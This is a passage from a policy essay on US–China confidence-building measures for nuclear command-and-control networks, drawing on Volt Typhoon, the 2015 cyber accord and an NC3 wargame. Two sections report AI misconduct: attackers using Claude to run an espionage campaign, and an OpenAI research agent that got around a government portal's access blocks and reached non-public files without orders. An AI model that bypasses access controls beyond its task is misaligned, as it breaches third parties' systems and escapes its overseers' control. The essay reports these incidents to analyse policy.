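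NTI's experts wanted Washington and Moscow to use their cyber hotline within hours of a suspected incident, and to agree beforehand on what information they would share. They also recommended advance notice of cyber exercises, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The Dutch research institute HCSS (2021) argues that this model does not address the main problems in cyberspace. Crews at sea can usually see the ship that is bothering them, but network defenders can rarely see an intruder.

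Even a measure that both presidents have signed may never be carried out. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches around the clock. NTI reports that disputes over taxes, liability and missile defense stalled the center for more than a decade.

The difficulty with hotlines to China is getting an answer. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists crises in which American officials could not get through. After the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing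 refused a call from the defense secretary on a line that Washington thought the two countries had set up for such an event.

Freeman and McFarland think the silence has several causes. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage risky American behavior by making it safer, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see crises as opportunities to gain leverage. And officials below the top will not talk to Americans until the leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days, and a government with a failing warning system may not have that long.

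The line did work in the fall of 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Freeman and McFarland point out that Beijing thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted reassurance. This suggests that a hotline might work better when China finds an intruder in its own NC3 than when the United States finds one and calls to accuse China.

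Freeman and McFarland would keep negotiating such channels but would not rely on them in a crisis. One alternative they discuss is a text-only line on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, put more weight on routine meetings. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain regular, narrow talks, and recommend the two countries' existing maritime safety talks as a model for AI incidents.

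Interest in hotlines extends beyond Washington. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's MI6, called on December 5 for crisis hotlines and incident reporting on AI with China (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*).

### Acting alone

A government can also limit itself without waiting for an agreement. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives involved no treaty or inspections. In *Attacking the Brain*, Iore (2025) cites them as a model for a nuclear power willing to take the first step on NC3.

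Levite and colleagues recommend that each government review any cyber operation before it begins. Officials would ask whether the tool could spread or cause unintended effects, what the country would lose if the target discovered it, and whether it was lawful. The American experts in the study wanted classified assessments of the risks of operations against Chinese NC3, and exercises in which operators and policymakers worked through possible misunderstandings. These steps would make an unintended attack less likely even if China did nothing in return.

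Other steps would make a state's own NC3 harder to disrupt. NTI recommends fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its nuclear systems for weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. Congress required one in its fiscal year 2022 defense law. NTI also wants governments to separate nuclear networks from conventional ones where they can, although it accepts that complete separation would be expensive. Separation would leave fewer dual-use systems to argue about and make an attack on a conventional network less likely to spread to a nuclear one.

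In the two-player game, better defenses reduce what an attacker can expect to gain. Suppose backup links and separate networks cut the gain from attacking alone from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same. A promise that had been worthless could then work again, provided each side was more than two-thirds sure the other would keep it.

The drawback of acting alone is that the rival may not notice. Soviet officials could see at least some signs of an American withdrawal in 1991, but Chinese officials cannot see a stricter approval rule inside US Cyber Command. Levite and colleagues say a government could adopt its oversight rules in total secrecy, which makes them easy to adopt, but they reassure nobody until the two sides talk.

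The rival may also misread what it notices. One Chinese participant in the study supported isolation, backups and more secure supply chains, but said that China would see resilience measures as a threat if they were meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability. US officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its promises under the 1991 initiatives, but they had no inspections to settle the question.

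### Barring every intrusion

The most demanding proposal would put NC3 networks off limits even to spies. NTI recommends this for the United States and Russia, in peacetime and in periods of tension. Levite and colleagues explore the same commitment for the United States and China.

If the pledge banned any intrusion into nuclear command networks, nobody would have to judge an intruder's purpose. Chinese code in an American command network would be a breach whatever it was there to do. An operator could not excuse it as routine espionage, and a commander who found it could cite a clear rule in a complaint.

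The two governments would still have to define what was off limits. In the most ambitious option that Levite and colleagues consider, they would agree on a general description, which could include command posts, early-warning systems, weapons, the links between them and even their power supplies. Alternatively, each side could draw up its own list and give it to the other. A state that kept its list secret would have to accept that the other might enter those systems by mistake without breaking the promise.

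In return, both countries would give up cyber espionage against NC3. They could still use satellites, intercepted signals and human agents, because the commitment that Levite and colleagues describe covers only intelligence gathering through cyber intrusion. NTI considers the loss small, arguing that information from inside these systems would probably not be decisive. It offers little evidence for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Acton's point that nuclear powers watch each other's forces for signs of a launch. Intelligence agencies could better judge how valuable the access is, but they have an interest in keeping it.

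A ban would make an intrusion easier to interpret once a state had discovered it, but would not help the state discover it. NTI warns that confident verification of any of the measures it proposes may be "very difficult, or even impossible", and calls for research into ways of monitoring a ban on spying. In the meantime, it suggests that either government could start by making a voluntary pledge on its own. It also concedes that a ban would not stop third parties from attacking the same networks, so a state that found an intruder would still have to establish who sent it.

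## What intrusions, past pledges and wargames show

Skeptics and supporters disagree about how quickly a victim can find and trace an intruder, whether an unverified promise changes what a state does, and whether leaders in a crisis would leave a rival's NC3 alone. There is some evidence on each point, but most of it is indirect. For example, none of the three intrusions described below is a known attack on NC3.

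### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date its intrusions into infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed the group about two years later, on May 24, 2023. But in February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*).

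If defenders had a 20% chance of catching an intruder each year, as in the earlier example, about one intruder in three would still be undiscovered after five years. Volt Typhoon does not show whether the real rate is higher or lower, because nobody can count the intruders that defenders never found. Some of its victims were small organizations with limited security, whereas NC3 networks are presumably better guarded.

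Investigators did better at attribution than at detection. In 2023 Microsoft had medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months later, the US agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, partly because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. So investigators can sometimes tell attack preparation from spying, given time and a target that spies would have little reason to choose, such as a water utility. The choice of target would not help them interpret an intrusion into NC3, because NC3 is also a target for ordinary espionage.

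China denied responsibility. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths* (2024), Mao Ning cited Chinese reports that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group, and accused the United States of planting Chinese text in its own hacking tools to frame other countries. Two months later, at a closed meeting in Geneva, a Chinese foreign ministry official linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The Americans took them as confirmation, although the Chinese officials never directly said China was responsible, according to the Journal passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*.

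The intrusions continued after they were exposed. In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used, but the group had been building another since late 2023. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors and government bodies, and do not consider their count complete (Kapko 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). Sources say the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities (DiMolfetta 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). The department maintains American nuclear warheads, among many other duties, but an intrusion there is not the same as one in NC3.

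This is a poor sign for the complaint procedure that Levite and colleagues proposed, in which a state that is caught has to withdraw. It is weaker evidence that China would break a pledge, because China had made no promise that clearly covered this conduct. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the US and China agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. That rule does not mention preparing to do damage, which is what US agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of. A pledge not to attack NC3 could also fail to cover preparations.

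### A spying campaign run by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious use of its coding tool. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how attackers tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic mapped the operation in ten days and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

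That is much faster than the Volt Typhoon investigation, mainly because the intruders were using Anthropic's service. The company could watch the attacker's side, which a victim normally cannot see. AI companies could therefore supply evidence, unavailable to either government, about whether a pledge is being kept. But a state preparing to attack NC3 could use its own model, or one that anyone can download and run privately, and then no outside company would be watching.

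The case also shows that a human-decision pledge might prohibit very little. People chose the targets, and Claude did most of what followed. A government that ran an operation against NC3 in the same way could say that a human had decided on the attack.

### An intrusion nobody ordered

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal AI agent to study public spending on medicine. When the Australian government's public portal for Medicare statistics blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The government believes the agent saw no personal information.

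OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing its models' misbehavior (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Documents released by the Australian government show that the company had recorded the incident by August 12 (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It waited until September 10 to email the agency that runs the portal, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there dealt with the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

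Sisson's worry about accidents is realistic. An agent entered a foreign government's system without orders, and its owner did not know for weeks. When the Australian prime minister announced the breach, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it.

A duty to report accidents would help only if each side monitored its own agents closely enough to notice when one occurred. The report would also have to reach an officer on duty, and a message to a public mailbox might not. In this case, nearly twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. That delay did little harm to a statistics portal but would be far too long for a warning network in a crisis.

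### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

The best test of an unverified cyber promise between the two countries began on September 25, 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an accord in Washington. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The accord did not ban spying on governments or provide for inspectors.

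China was under US pressure when it made the promise. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit US officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Successful intrusions by these groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot fully explain it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and the American indictments and threat of sanctions.

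The remaining hackers may also have become more careful. FireEye described a shift to fewer, more focused operations, and outsiders cannot easily tell a hacker who has stopped from one who is better hidden. The theft also did not stop completely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the accord, starting the day after the announcement.

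By 2018, US officials were saying China had broken its pledge. In March the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese intrusions into American commercial networks had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking more than 45 technology companies, among other victims, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The alleged campaign ran from 2006 to 2018, which suggests that some of the theft continued while FireEye's numbers were falling.

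The accord probably changed some conduct for a while, but it came with a threat of sanctions, and the timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Supporters of a pledge on NC3 would have to identify a threat or benefit that would encourage compliance in the same way. An accord on NC3 would also be harder to monitor. Many of the companies that suffered commercial theft hired firms such as FireEye, which could compare intrusions across clients and publish the totals. Intrusions into NC3 would target two militaries that keep such findings secret, so outsiders could not compile similar totals, and each government would have data only on intrusions into its own systems.

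### What players did with a way into NC3

No government has published a record of how its leaders weighed a cyberattack on a rival's NC3 in a nuclear crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame instead. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state whose equally strong neighbor had seized a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

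The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbor's NC3 that would probably succeed and would stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Some learned that the neighbor had such an exploit against them. Others faced both situations or neither. After discussing each scenario, the team wrote a plan from a list of sixteen actions, and the players answered a survey.

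| Team's condition | Used exploit, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None provided | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | None provided | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Players often saw a cyberattack on NC3 as covert and less escalatory than an air strike. Such cyberattacks also encouraged larger attacks. Of 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed disabling the neighbor's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means.

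The results partly support the supporters' case, but only for the early part of a crisis. In the first scenario, vulnerable teams used their exploit about half as often as teams that were not vulnerable, so fear of being attacked the same way restrained some of them. By the second scenario that restraint had gone, much as the two-player game would predict.

Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, though many scholars had feared they would. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. But a number of vulnerable teams responded by authorizing lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful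 attack on NC3 alone, and planned to tell the neighbor so.

A government that fears an intruder in its NC3 therefore has a reason to take people out of the launch decision, even though Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A credible pledge not to attack NC3 could weaken that reason, as could backup links, which a country can build without an agreement. Schneider and colleagues recommend more resilient networks partly because an attacker who doubts that an exploit will work is less likely to use it.

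The game is a limited guide to a real crisis. The players faced no live opponent and no consequences, and 71% were Americans. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be, to see whether even an extreme capability would matter. The two fictional states were equally strong, unlike the United States and China. The 115 teams were also spread over four conditions, so the 21% that used nuclear weapons may be only about six teams.

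The game did not include a pledge, which is its largest gap as evidence about pledges. It shows that the temptation to attack NC3 is strong, but not whether leaders who had publicly promised not to attack it would have behaved differently.

### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

However, Schneider and colleagues review case studies, experiments and wargames that find little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

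AI may change this less than people expect, although the evidence is old. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and saw no effect on strategy. The games took place before AI agents broke into government systems in 2026.

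These findings weaken the claim that any intrusion into NC3 would start a war. But most past cyber operations did not threaten a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so calm responses to them are weak evidence of how a government would respond to one that did. In the wargame, the danger came mostly from teams that were confident in their exploit, while the victims were relatively cautious. A ban on access would address the danger from a confident attacker if the attacker kept to it, but a hotline that calms the victim would not.

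### What each side could check

Some parts of a pledge produce evidence that someone other than the attacker can see.

| Commitment | Who could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | The other government, against its own findings | Incidents that neither side noticed, or that only the intruder knew about |
| Answer the channel | Both governments, through test messages and response times | Whether the answer is true |
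| Publish approval rules | Anyone can read them; only domestic overseers can see whether officials follow them | Secret exceptions and unauthorized operations |
| Separate nuclear from conventional networks | Each country's own auditors, and the rival only if it receives evidence | Hidden connections, and intruders already inside the nuclear network |

Incident reports are most informative when they concern something the other side has already found. Suppose China discovers an American agent in a command network and waits a few days before complaining. If Washington reports the agent first, China learns that American monitoring works and that Washington will admit a mistake. If no report comes, China cannot tell whether Washington is hiding the agent or has failed to notice it, as OpenAI did for weeks.

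The channel is the easiest to test, because the two militaries could send messages at unannounced times and record how long replies took. Prompt replies in quiet months would not guarantee an answer in a crisis, however, because China has often left American calls unanswered.

Approval rules are easier to check in the United States than in China. US law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The committees could compare those notices with a published rule that only the president may approve an operation against NC3, although they could not share the details with Beijing. China's legislature is not comparably independent, so Americans could read a Chinese rule but would have little evidence that anyone was following it.

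Separating networks would be the most useful of the four to a defender and the hardest to demonstrate. Auditors could trace the connections, but a map detailed enough to convince the rival would also help it plan an attack. Even a perfect audit would show only how the network was connected on the day of the inspection. Like the other three checks, it could not establish that no intruder was present. The incident reports, hotline log and published rules would look the same whether the network was clean or an intruder had gone unnoticed in it for five years.
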